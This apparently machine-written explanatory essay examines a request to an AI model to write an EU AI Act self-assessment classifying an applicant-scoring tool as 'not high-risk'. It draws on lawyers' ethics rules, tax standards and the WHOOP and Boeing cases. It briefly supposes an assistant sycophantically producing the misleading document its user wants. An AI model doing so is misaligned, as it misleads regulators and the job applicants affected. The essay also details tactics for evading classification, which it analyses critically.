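# How an AI assistant should respond when a user wants help understating a system's regulatory risk

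## The request and the rules behind it

Many product rules sort products into risk classes and attach heavier duties to the higher classes. Often the company that makes a product classifies it first, and a regulator checks the result later, if at all. The company can therefore understate the risk, which means presenting the class as lower than the known facts and the best reading of the law support. It can now ask an AI assistant, a language model that answers requests, writes documents and sometimes acts for its user, to draft the classification. How should the assistant respond when the user has chosen the risk class in advance?

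In one hypothetical case, a company sells employers in the European Union software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and ranks them for recruiters. The company's head of product asks an AI assistant to "write our assessment so the tool comes out as not high-risk."

"High-risk" is a term from the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. Systems at the top level are illegal. High-risk systems, at the second level, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. The two lower levels are limited and minimal risk. The "assessment" is the company's self-assessment, a documented judgment of which level its system belongs to.

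The request may be innocent. The head of product may believe the tool is harmless, or may have heard that the Act has exemptions and want to use one. Or everyone at the company may know the tool is high-risk and want a document that denies it. The same eleven-word request fits all of these cases, and an assistant prone to sycophancy (drifting toward what the user wants to hear) could produce the same document in each.

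The pressure to understate risk is mostly financial. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Gowling WLG, a system's classification determines a company's compliance burden and cost of deployment. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, train it on data that meet set quality criteria, write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. None of these duties apply to a tool that is not high-risk. The list covers only the duties mentioned in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Union law that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

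The person who assigns the risk class also gains from a low one. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. So the company in the example is the provider even if a contractor wrote all the code. The employers who use the tool are "deployers", who have their own duties but do not write this assessment.

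Like the AI Act, other laws let companies classify their own products. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer applies classification rules to its own device and places it in class I, IIa, IIb or III. Most class I devices then go on sale without any outside body examining them first. Under American export law, an exporter may decide for itself which entry on the Commerce Control List covers its product, and that entry helps determine whether the exporter needs a licence. In both regimes, someone in the company would like a particular answer and could make the same request to an assistant.

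### Article 6, step by step

Article 6 of the Act classifies a system as high-risk if it meets either of two sets of conditions.

The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product-safety law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly. AI used solely for things like convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The applicant-scoring tool is office software, so the head of product can truthfully write that the product route does not apply, but the other route still could.

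That other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, which range from biometrics and critical infrastructure to border control and the courts. Employment is the fourth. Point 4(a), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. A tool that scores each applicant is evaluating candidates, and if it also puts the low scorers at the bottom of a long list, it comes close to filtering them.

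This route depends on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and the technical documentation. The company therefore can't settle the purpose through its own assessment alone. An assessment that describes a modest filing aid will carry little weight if the company's sales deck promises recruiters that the best people will appear at the top. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, adds that providers are responsible for describing that purpose clearly and unambiguously.

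Some recruitment-related software falls outside point 4(a). In its published hiring examples, the European Commission excludes a checker for discriminatory wording in job ads and a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs, neither of which selects candidates. The scoring tool can't be excluded on similar grounds, so the argument has to rely on the exemption.

Article 6(3) takes some listed systems back out of the high-risk class. The general idea, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, is that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. That applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

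- (a) it performs a narrow procedural task;
- (b) it improves the result of something a human has already finished;
- (c) it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to one of the listed uses.

Condition (a) covers software that books interviews, or that checks a bar membership number against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The European Commission also includes a system that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. That system takes the same input as the scoring tool and serves the same customer at the same stage of hiring. But it leaves recruiters to assess the applicants, whereas the scoring tool rates them before a recruiter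 opens the list.

Condition (b) does not apply because nobody has evaluated the applicants before the scoring tool runs. In the Commission's example, a writing assistant polishes promotion reports after managers have settled their ratings and recommendations. Condition (c) does not apply either, because it covers reviews of past decisions, such as a company's audit of its old, anonymised hiring decisions for bias, and the scoring tool works on live applications.

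That leaves (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples show that a hiring tool can fail this condition even if a human recruiter makes every decision, which is the argument a motivated drafter would make. Its first hiring example is a matching and ranking tool whose users keep full discretion to review or override it. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another example, a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview, fails for the same reason. In the employment area, the Commission does accept as preparatory software that collects attendance records already entered by staff and lays them out in a report, with no scores or flags.

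Law firms read the Commission's position the same way. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* warns that a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even when a recruiter formally makes the decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change the classification and counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, is preparatory or improves finished human work.

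Even if the head of product found a way around all that, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the last part of Article 6(3), whichever condition it meets. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Profiling there means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. Software that reads a named person's application and scores that person's suitability seems to clearly fit this definition.

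The argument that the tool evaluates a document and not a person is weak, because the score attaches to the applicant and stands for how well he or she would do the job. In its hiring examples, though, the European Commission relies on profiling only once, for software that produces risk scores from background checks. It excludes the ranking and scoring tools because of their influence on the decision. The tool is therefore high-risk, since the company would have to win on both profiling and influence to avoid that classification, and it looks likely to lose on both.

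### How firm the Commission's reading is

Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it missed the deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, and its hiring examples take the same approach. The draft also covers disclaimers and systems split into parts. The consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The examples may still change before adoption.

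The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be law even in their final version. They state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may therefore disagree with the Commission in good faith. But Article 80 requires authorities to use the Commission's guidelines when they re-examine a provider's classification, so a provider who departs from them should expect to have to explain why. The guidelines hardly matter for the scoring tool, because point 4(a) explicitly mentions evaluating candidates and the profiling bar is in the Act itself.

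### What the company has to write down, and who can see it

A provider that considers a listed system not high-risk must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and must give that document to the national authorities if they ask for it. The head of product wants this document, so the assistant would effectively be writing a legal record.

Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in the 2026 amendment. *AI Omnibus*, a statement from the digital-rights network EDRi, describes a joint letter in which sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals objected to the proposal. They complained that providers could skip registration simply by claiming that their systems were not high-risk.

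The European Union's amending regulation keeps the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removes two items from the form the provider fills in. Going by the older text that SpringLex (2024) reproduces, these are the short summary of the grounds for the "not high-risk" conclusion and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. An outsider using the database could therefore learn that the applicant-scoring company claims, say, condition (d), but not why. The reasoning stays in the company's files unless an authority requests it, so the honesty of the original document matters more than it did before.

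A provider who claims that its system is not on the Annex III list seems to need neither the documented assessment nor the registration, since both duties apply to listed systems. That would tempt some companies, but the claim would not work for the scoring tool because it is plainly on the list.

### Article 80 and the fines

Article 80 deals with providers who have used the exemption wrongly. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale) must re-evaluate a system if the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider's "not high-risk" label is wrong. If the authority finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU.

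Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or, under paragraph 7, if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. That purpose is usually hard to prove. A saved instruction to make the tool come out as not high-risk would make it a good deal easier to prove, but would not be conclusive, because someone who sincerely believed the exemption applied could have written the same words.

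Paragraph 7 refers to Article 99 for the amount. Article 99 is the Act's general article on penalties, which has several tiers and does not mention misclassification by name. The most likely tier is the one for breach of a provider's basic duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* lists as up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate tier, up to €7.5 million or 1%, covers giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A slanted self-assessment handed over at an authority's request could fall under that tier as well.

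For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the applicant-scoring company is a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000 for the misclassification and €200,000 for the misleading reply. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million and €10 million.

These are maximums. When authorities set the actual fine, they consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what the company gained, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. An honest mistake that the provider corrects on time draws no fine under Article 80. But authorities can also fine negligence under Article 99, so lack of intent is not a complete defence.

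### When the rules start to apply

Most high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

The postponement covers the sections of the Act that contain Article 6 and the main duties, but not the section on registration. It also doesn't cover Article 80, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page lists as applying from 2 August 2026. Taken literally, *Article 49* already requires a provider to register once it has concluded that its system is exempt under Article 6(3), although Article 6(3) does not yet apply to hiring tools. It is unclear how an authority would treat this in the meantime. A provider already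 relying on the exemption would be prudent to register.

A grace period could help the head of product more than any argument about preparatory tasks. High-risk systems already on the market before the start date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If the scoring tool is on sale to private employers before 2 December 2027, the company may be able to keep selling it without taking on the high-risk duties, at least until a significant redesign, which may come soon for software that its makers keep retraining. The grace period affects when the duties apply but doesn't lower the tool's class, so an assessment that called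 the tool "not high-risk" would be wrong before the deadline for the same reasons as after it.

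## Ways of arriving at a lower risk class

A company can have good reasons for wanting a lower risk class. Gowling WLG says that classifying a system too high is also a mistake, because it adds unnecessary cost, slows innovation and can make a company miss its market. An assistant has to distinguish honest ways of reaching a lower class from dishonest ones.

A company can understate its risk class by honest mistake, because understatement depends on the facts and the law, not on motive. Evasion is narrower and means using a false statement, concealment or a purely cosmetic change to escape a rule that applies. Advocacy means making the best case for a position without misstating or hiding material facts. But a company that presents a weak reading of the law as its considered conclusion understates the class even if every fact it states is true.

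The applicant-scoring tool is too clearly high-risk to test these distinctions on its own. Suppose the same company also sells two simpler products, a converter that puts CVs into a common format and a licence checker that flags applications lacking a licence the job advert requires, such as a forklift permit.

The converter is clearly exempt. The European Commission accepts software that converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories, as long as it attaches no evaluative weight to them. It is less clear which condition of Article 6(3) exempts the converter. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats a change of format as a narrow procedural task in one place and as a preparatory task in another. It also allows both conditions to apply to a task that comes before the assessment of candidates, so the provider could reasonably name both.

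Whether the licence checker qualifies for a lower risk class is debatable. In its favour, it resembles the exempt check of bar membership against a register. The European Commission also treats a forklift permit as an objective job requirement, not a personal trait, when it discusses allocating work to existing staff. Checking for a licence doesn't seem to be profiling either, since the Commission says profiling requires some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person.

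The register check is exempt because it only confirms a credential, whereas the licence checker compares the application with the advert. The Commission classes software that assesses a candidate's fit with the selection criteria as high-risk if the result may restrict access to a job. It also says the exemption should be read narrowly. The company has a decent case if recruiters still see a flagged application in its usual place with a note attached, but a poor one if the application disappears from the list, because the checker is then filtering applicants.

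### Changing the product

The safest way to reach a lower risk class is to build a product that belongs there. If the company removed the scores and rankings from its tool and sold the remaining searchable CV database, the product would clearly match one of the Commission's exempt examples. But if the software still calculated a score and used it to order the CVs, recruiters would get the same ranking without seeing the number.

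The converter needs no change, though a later update could disqualify it from the exemption. The European Commission does not accept software as narrowly procedural if it marks material as "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessor. A feature that highlights an applicant's most relevant jobs would come close to doing that.

The Commission suggests, in an example outside hiring, that software which flags incomplete forms and sends them back to the applicant for correction could count as a narrow procedural task. The company could model its licence checker on this example by having it ask applicants to supply a missing licence. The checker would then look more like the Commission's example than like screening. That classification would still be arguable, because some applicants have no licence to send and the recruiter will eventually find out.

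A provider can also change the product's intended purpose, for example by no longer selling to recruiters, rewriting its instructions and marketing to match, and disabling the hiring features. The European Commission asks that such limits be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

### Arguing openly for one reading

The company could instead leave the product unchanged and argue that the rule puts it in a lower class. For the scoring tool, it might argue that ranking is only preparatory. This is honest advocacy if the document describes the score and acknowledges that the Commission takes the opposite view, but the argument clearly fails. A self-assessment that adopted it as the company's conclusion would understate the risk class, even if the company were open about the facts.

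Open argument suits the licence checker much better, and the converter hardly needs an argument. For the licence checker, the company would explain what happens to flagged applications, rely on the bar-membership example and admit that the Commission's passage on selection criteria supports the opposite conclusion. Before committing itself, it can also put questions to the European Commission's AI Act service desk and to market surveillance authorities, as the Commission invites providers in doubt to do. In *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, Wesley Horion of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects such dialogue to settle the remaining ambiguities. He considers self-assessment a deliberate way to cut administrative burdens, not a loophole.

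### Describing the product selectively

Every description leaves something out. An omission becomes a problem when the missing fact could change the class.

The sentence "The software organises applications and presents them to recruiters in a searchable list" is true of the scoring tool, but it understates the tool's risk class because it omits the score. A reader would conclude that the tool resembles the exempt CV database.

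The self-assessment that the European Commission expects makes it hard to claim an exemption wrongly by accident. The provider has to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls within the high-risk list, name the condition that exempts it and explain why that condition applies, and explain why the system does no profiling. To explain that last point for the scoring tool, the provider must either mention the score or knowingly leave it out.

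For the licence checker, the critical fact may be a default setting. If the software hides flagged applications unless a recruiter changes the setting, a document that only mentions "flags" is clearly misleading. Leaving out the converter's list of supported file types does no harm, but leaving out that the converter prepares CVs for the company's own scoring tool could, because that connection may change its class.

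### Changing only labels, disclaimers or system boundaries

Most of the European Commission's draft statements against avoidance concern changes of this sort. According to one, excluding high-risk uses in, say, the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote those uses. The scoring company therefore gains nothing from a clause reading "not for use in hiring decisions" if it promises recruiters a shortlist in its sales deck. Relabelling the tool as general software that "ranks any set of documents" would not help either, because when a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats its intended purpose as including them, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

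Renaming the score an "alignment indicator" does not change the system's risk class either. Instructing a human to confirm each rejection also leaves it unchanged, because high-risk systems need human oversight anyway, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) points out.

A more elaborate method is to split the product. The scoring company could sell a parser that extracts skills from CVs, a matcher that compares them with the job description and a sorter that orders the list, with a separate self-assessment for each. The European Commission would assess them together, because it treats several AI systems as one if their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It says it does this to prevent "circumvention" by system design. A module that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption inside such a combination. The same approach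 covers AI agents that pass work to one another.

The Commission makes an exception for "genuinely separable" parts, which must perform strictly procedural or preparatory functions and must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The converter qualifies when the company sells it on its own, but probably not when its output goes into the company's own scoring tool.

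The case is harder if a customer connects the stand-alone converter to another firm's scoring software. The converter's provider neither built nor intended that combination, so its own exemption arguably still applies. But the customer may take on the provider's duties. The European Commission notes that this can happen under Article 25 of the Act when someone changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

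Calling the licence checker a "completeness check" is accurate if the software returns unfinished applications, but misleading if recruiters use its flags to reject people.

### Stating something false

The scoring tool evaluates applicants, so anyone who writes "The tool does not evaluate applicants" to get a lower risk class is evading the rule. Writing "Recruiters see every application" is just as clearly evasive if the licence checker rejects flagged applications automatically.

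A false statement and an understated class are separate problems. Suppose the company writes that the converter stores no personal data, although it does. The converter would be exempt either way, so its class is right. But the company has put a false statement in a document that an authority may request, and it could be fined for providing misleading information.

### Why real ambiguity remains

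The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no method for calculating them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method in the Commission's documents either, from its original impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the interpretation that gives the lowest risk.

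The probability of harm depends on whether it is measured per application or per year. Suppose the scoring tool wrongly ruins one application in 10,000, and the errors are independent. The chance of harm is 0.01% per application, but if the tool handles 20,000 applications a year, the chance that it ruins at least one of them is about 86%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants a low risk class will quote the per-application figure.

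Missing data can also lead to a lower risk class. A strictly frequentist method estimates probability only from observed cases, so a harm that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this gives providers a reason to collect less data. Severity is even harder to measure than probability, because lost privacy and unequal treatment have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by seriousness instead of pricing them.

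The two quantities then need combining. A common method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The expected risk of a possible harm E is its probability, P(E), multiplied by its severity, s(E). A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 has an expected risk of 0.01. A harm with a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 10 has an expected risk of 0.1, which is ten times as high. A regulator who looked at severity first would start with the rare, grave harm and might never examine the mild, frequent one. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies that regulators should consider severity first and also weigh harms against the system's purpose and the costs of regulation.

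How far this affects the exemption is disputed. Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) as requiring the provider to assess the concrete risk, and treat the four conditions as signs that the risk is low. The European Commission rejects any separate assessment of risk beyond those conditions. The article's wording seems to favour the Commission, because it ties the exemption to meeting one of the four conditions. If the Commission is right, a provider can't use its own risk calculation to take a system out of the high-risk class.

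Providers would still have to interpret words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". Under the Commission's draft, software evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, but the exemption depends on whether it "materially" influences the outcome, and the Commission gives no measure for either word. The licence checker could influence the decision appreciably but not materially.

### A disclosure test

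Whether a company's argument for a lower risk class is honest usually depends on whether it would still stand if the regulator knew everything the company knows.

Removing the scoring function passes this disclosure test because inspecting the product would confirm the change. The open argument for the licence checker also passes because it already includes the important facts. The "searchable list" description fails once the regulator learns of the score, the hiring disclaimer once the regulator reads the sales deck, and the three-way split once the regulator sees how the parts fit together.

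A company may have good reason to keep trade secrets such as its source code and customer list, and it can pass the test without publishing them. The test is only whether its argument would still hold if the regulator knew what was being withheld. Secrecy is harmless if the code has no bearing on the risk class. If the code contains a hidden ranking, the company can describe it to the authority in confidence. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, has applied since August 2025, according to a European Parliament timeline based on European Commission data.

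Taken literally, the test gives the wrong result for privileged legal advice. Suppose a lawyer tells the company in a private memo that its argument about the licence checker will probably lose. A regulator who read the memo might dismiss the argument, even though the argument would be no weaker. Companies would also stop seeking frank advice if they had to share it. The test should therefore cover facts about the system and its use, but not legal opinions about them. If the memo also mentions that customers automatically reject flagged applicants, that fact still counts. The head of product's request may be relevant to motive, but it doesn't change the system's risk class.

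The test can also be too easy to pass. A company that never checks how recruiters use its scores has few awkward facts to disclose, so "every fact the company knows" should include what it could readily find in its own logs and customer contracts. A company could also pass by disclosing everything about its scoring tool, yet still give the tool too low a risk class because it misreads the law and insists that scoring is not evaluation.

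### WHOOP and Boeing

WHOOP, an American maker of fitness bands, openly disputed how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, classified its product. The company sold its Blood Pressure Insights feature, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, without FDA authorisation. According to the FDA's warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), WHOOP acknowledged this in two calls. In its own letter, the company argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosing or treating disease, and that a statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software covered it.

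The FDA rejected both arguments, reasoning that a blood-pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the label never mentions either. It cited the feature's colour-coded gauge and the advertising of "medical-grade health & performance insights" on WHOOP's website. In the agency's view, WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also said the feature was not low-risk because a falsely low reading could delay treatment.

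WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2019 wellness policy with *General Wellness* (2026). Non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products if they are intended strictly for wellness and meet other conditions, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). For example, the output must not pose a safety risk or substitute for an FDA-authorised device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026).

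The FDA closed the case in June 2026. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* counted this as a victory for the company, but the outcome only partly supported WHOOP's argument. Krueger (2026), who signed the closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, relied on changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling as well as on the new guidance. The FDA did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version, but Krueger did not concede that the feature fell outside the definition of a medical device.

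The order of events does not show that WHOOP caused the policy change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* links the change to advancing technology and a wider lack of clarity about wearables and AI.

WHOOP passes the disclosure test on the central facts, since the FDA knew what the feature did and that it lacked authorisation. Disclosure did not make the sales lawful in 2025. The company kept selling at its own risk after the FDA warned of possible seizure, injunction and civil penalties.

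Boeing's case concerned pilot training rather than a risk class, but there too a regulator set requirements based on what a company told it. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration, determines what training pilots need for a new aircraft. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that older 737s lacked. In an agreement filed in court, the US Department of Justice (2021) stated that two of Boeing's 737 MAX flight technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS.

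In a statement quoted by Inside Defense, Boeing described an "intentional failure to inform" the FAA group about changes to the software. In a later agreement, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had "fraudulently obtained" a training determination based on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". The conduct therefore combined selective description with falsehood. It fails the disclosure test because the FAA group made its determination without the facts that Boeing's employees had withheld or misstated.

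Prosecutors also alleged that Boeing left essential details about MCAS out of aircraft manuals and pilot-training materials, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021). Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading pushed the nose down and the pilots could not regain control, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. The criminal charge concerned the deception of the FAA, not the crashes. Boeing avoided prosecution in 2021 by agreeing to a $2.5 billion settlement, including a $243.6 million fine, but prosecutors later accused it of breaking the terms.

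## What a lawyer may do for a client who wants a lower class

The head of product could take the same request to a lawyer. Clients have long asked lawyers and tax advisers for a particular answer, and both professions have detailed rules about how far an adviser may go to provide it.

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some version. A lawyer in Paris or Berlin is subject to other rules, but the Model Rules deal closely with this kind of request.

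### Advocates and advisers

The Model Rules begin by distinguishing a lawyer's roles. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), course material from an association of in-house lawyers, reprints the text. As an adviser, a lawyer gives the client "an informed understanding" of its rights and obligations and explains what they mean in practice. As an advocate, a lawyer "zealously asserts the client's position under the rules of the adversary ...".

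Suppose the company goes to court to challenge an authority's ruling that its licence checker, which flags applications lacking a required licence, is high-risk. Its advocate can base the case on the exempt check of bar membership and say little about the Commission's opposing passage on selection criteria. The authority's lawyer will raise that passage, and a judge will weigh both. Even then, Rule 3.3 forbids the advocate to make false statements to the court and requires them to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has missed it.

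An adviser is involved earlier, when the company is deciding whether to sell the checker as exempt. The managers need to know about the opposing passage and how a court is likely to treat it. If the adviser instead gives them the argument meant for court, they will think their position is stronger than it is, and nobody in the room will correct them.

A lawyer can be both adviser and advocate for the same client at different times. The head of product is mixing the two roles by asking for an advocate's argument written up as an adviser's conclusion.

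### What the Model Rules allow

Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. Its wording has hardly changed since 1983, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025). An official comment lets the lawyer soften the presentation as far as honesty permits, but the lawyer should not withhold advice because the client is likely to dislike it. The lawyer could begin with the good news that the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, but must also tell the client that the scoring tool is high-risk. Lawyers usually wait for a client to ask for advice, but they may have to offer it unasked if the client's plan is likely to have serious legal consequences. They may also raise moral considerations and effects on other people, including the job applicants in this case.

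Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to advise or assist a client in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may still discuss the legal consequences of any plan and help the client make a good-faith effort to work out what a law means. A comment to the rule distinguishes analysing questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime or fraud with impunity. So a lawyer can explain when an authority must re-examine a "not high-risk" label, but can't help the company hide the score from that authority as part of a fraud. Another comment recognises that testing what a regulation means may involve disobeying the government's interpretation of it, so a lawyer may be able to help a provider who openly rejects the Commission's view of the licence checker.

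Under the Model Rules, fraud requires a purpose to deceive, so this ban doesn't cover a careless misstatement. A company that sincerely but wrongly calls its tool "not high-risk" may owe a fine under the AI Act, but it hasn't committed fraud, and Rule 1.2(d) would not stop a lawyer from helping it. Under Rule 2.1, a lawyer who saw the mistake would still have to point it out.

Rule 3.1 gives advocates more latitude. In a legal proceeding, a lawyer may make any argument that has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, including a good-faith argument for changing the law. The argument can qualify even if the lawyer expects to lose. But the rule covers bringing and defending proceedings. A company that classifies its own product has not begun one, so it cannot rely on the rule to justify a merely non-frivolous argument in its self-assessment.

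Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to outsiders. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact if that is the only way to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule prevents it. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* confirms that the rule applies to regulatory matters and that a client cannot require a lawyer to lie. The lawyer has no general duty to volunteer facts that help the other side. But a partly true, misleading statement can be a misrepresentation, and describing the scoring tool to an authority as a "searchable list" would probably be a misrepresentation of this kind.

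### When a lawyer "knows"

Rules 1.2(d) and 4.1 depend on what the lawyer knows, which gives some clients a reason to withhold facts from their lawyers and some lawyers a reason not to ask. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge but allow it to be inferred from circumstances.

Outside litigation, the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) treats a lawyer as knowing that a client wants help with a crime or fraud if the facts before the lawyer make this highly probable and the lawyer deliberately fails to inquire. This is called wilful blindness, and American criminal courts treat it in much the same way. Some courts have also disciplined lawyers who were merely careless and should have known, while others have refused to. The Association points out that the Model Rules generally use the words "reasonably should know" where that standard applies.

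Courts can reach different results on suspicious facts. In one of the Association's examples, Oregon's Supreme Court disbarred a lawyer for his part in money laundering and rejected his defence that a talented con man had duped him. In another, Iowa's Supreme Court declined to infer that a lawyer knew of his client's fraudulent transfer. The client was sophisticated, had deceived the lawyer, and had for years used him mostly to prepare final paperwork.

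Suppose the head of product tells the lawyer that the scoring tool is only a searchable list, but the lawyer has seen a sales deck promising recruiters that the best candidates appear at the top. Even if the deck doesn't make fraud highly probable, the lawyer should ask what determines the order, because the duty of competence includes looking into the facts. If the lawyer needs the answer to judge whether the plan is legal and the company refuses to give it, the lawyer must ordinarily turn down the work or withdraw. The American Bar Association also doesn't allow the lawyer to avoid the inquiry by agreeing to leave legality out of the assignment.

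Lawyers need not investigate every client for hidden wrongdoing, and after a reasonable inquiry they can ordinarily believe an otherwise trustworthy client even if some doubt remains. Lawyers who make a reasonable judgment don't break the rules just because it later turns out to be wrong.

In August 2023 the Association made the duty more explicit by amending Rule 1.16(a), which now requires a lawyer to inquire into the facts of each representation before accepting or continuing it (quoted in American Inns of Court, *Factual Inquiry in Accepting and Continuing Representations*). Under a 2024 opinion on the amendment, reported by Bloomberg Law, the lawyer "need not resolve all doubts". Each jurisdiction decides whether to adopt the change, and the D.C. Bar (2026) published a report on it for comment in March 2026.

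### How tax law grades a weak position

Rule 3.1 separates frivolous arguments from non-frivolous ones. US tax law needs finer distinctions because taxpayers, like AI providers, first classify their own affairs, and the authority checks only some of those classifications.

A tax position is "more likely than not" correct if its chance of success is above 50%. eCFR's *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*, a current federal regulation, sets a somewhat lower standard called "substantial authority." A position meets it if the legal sources supporting the position carry substantial weight compared with those against it. Statutes, regulations, proposed regulations, official rulings and court cases count as sources. A tax professional's opinion does not, although the sources behind it may. The taxpayer's belief is irrelevant, and two opposite positions can both have substantial authority.

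"Reasonable basis" is lower still, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6662–3 Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011) describes it as "a relatively high standard". A position that is "merely arguable" does not meet it. So an argument that Rule 3.1 allows in court can still be too weak for a tax return.

These grades determine whether tax return preparers risk a penalty. Under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist, a preparer who knew or should have known of an unreasonable position that led to an underpayment owes the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for that return. The preparer avoids the penalty for an ordinary position if it has substantial authority, or if it has a reasonable basis and the return discloses it. Tax shelter positions must meet the stricter "more likely than not" standard.

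| Standard | Approximate chance of success | What a preparer can do without risking this penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20% (practitioners' convention) | Prepare an ordinary return that discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | 40% (practitioners' convention) | Prepare an ordinary return without disclosing the position |
| More likely than not | Above 50% (set by regulation) | Prepare a return that involves a tax shelter |

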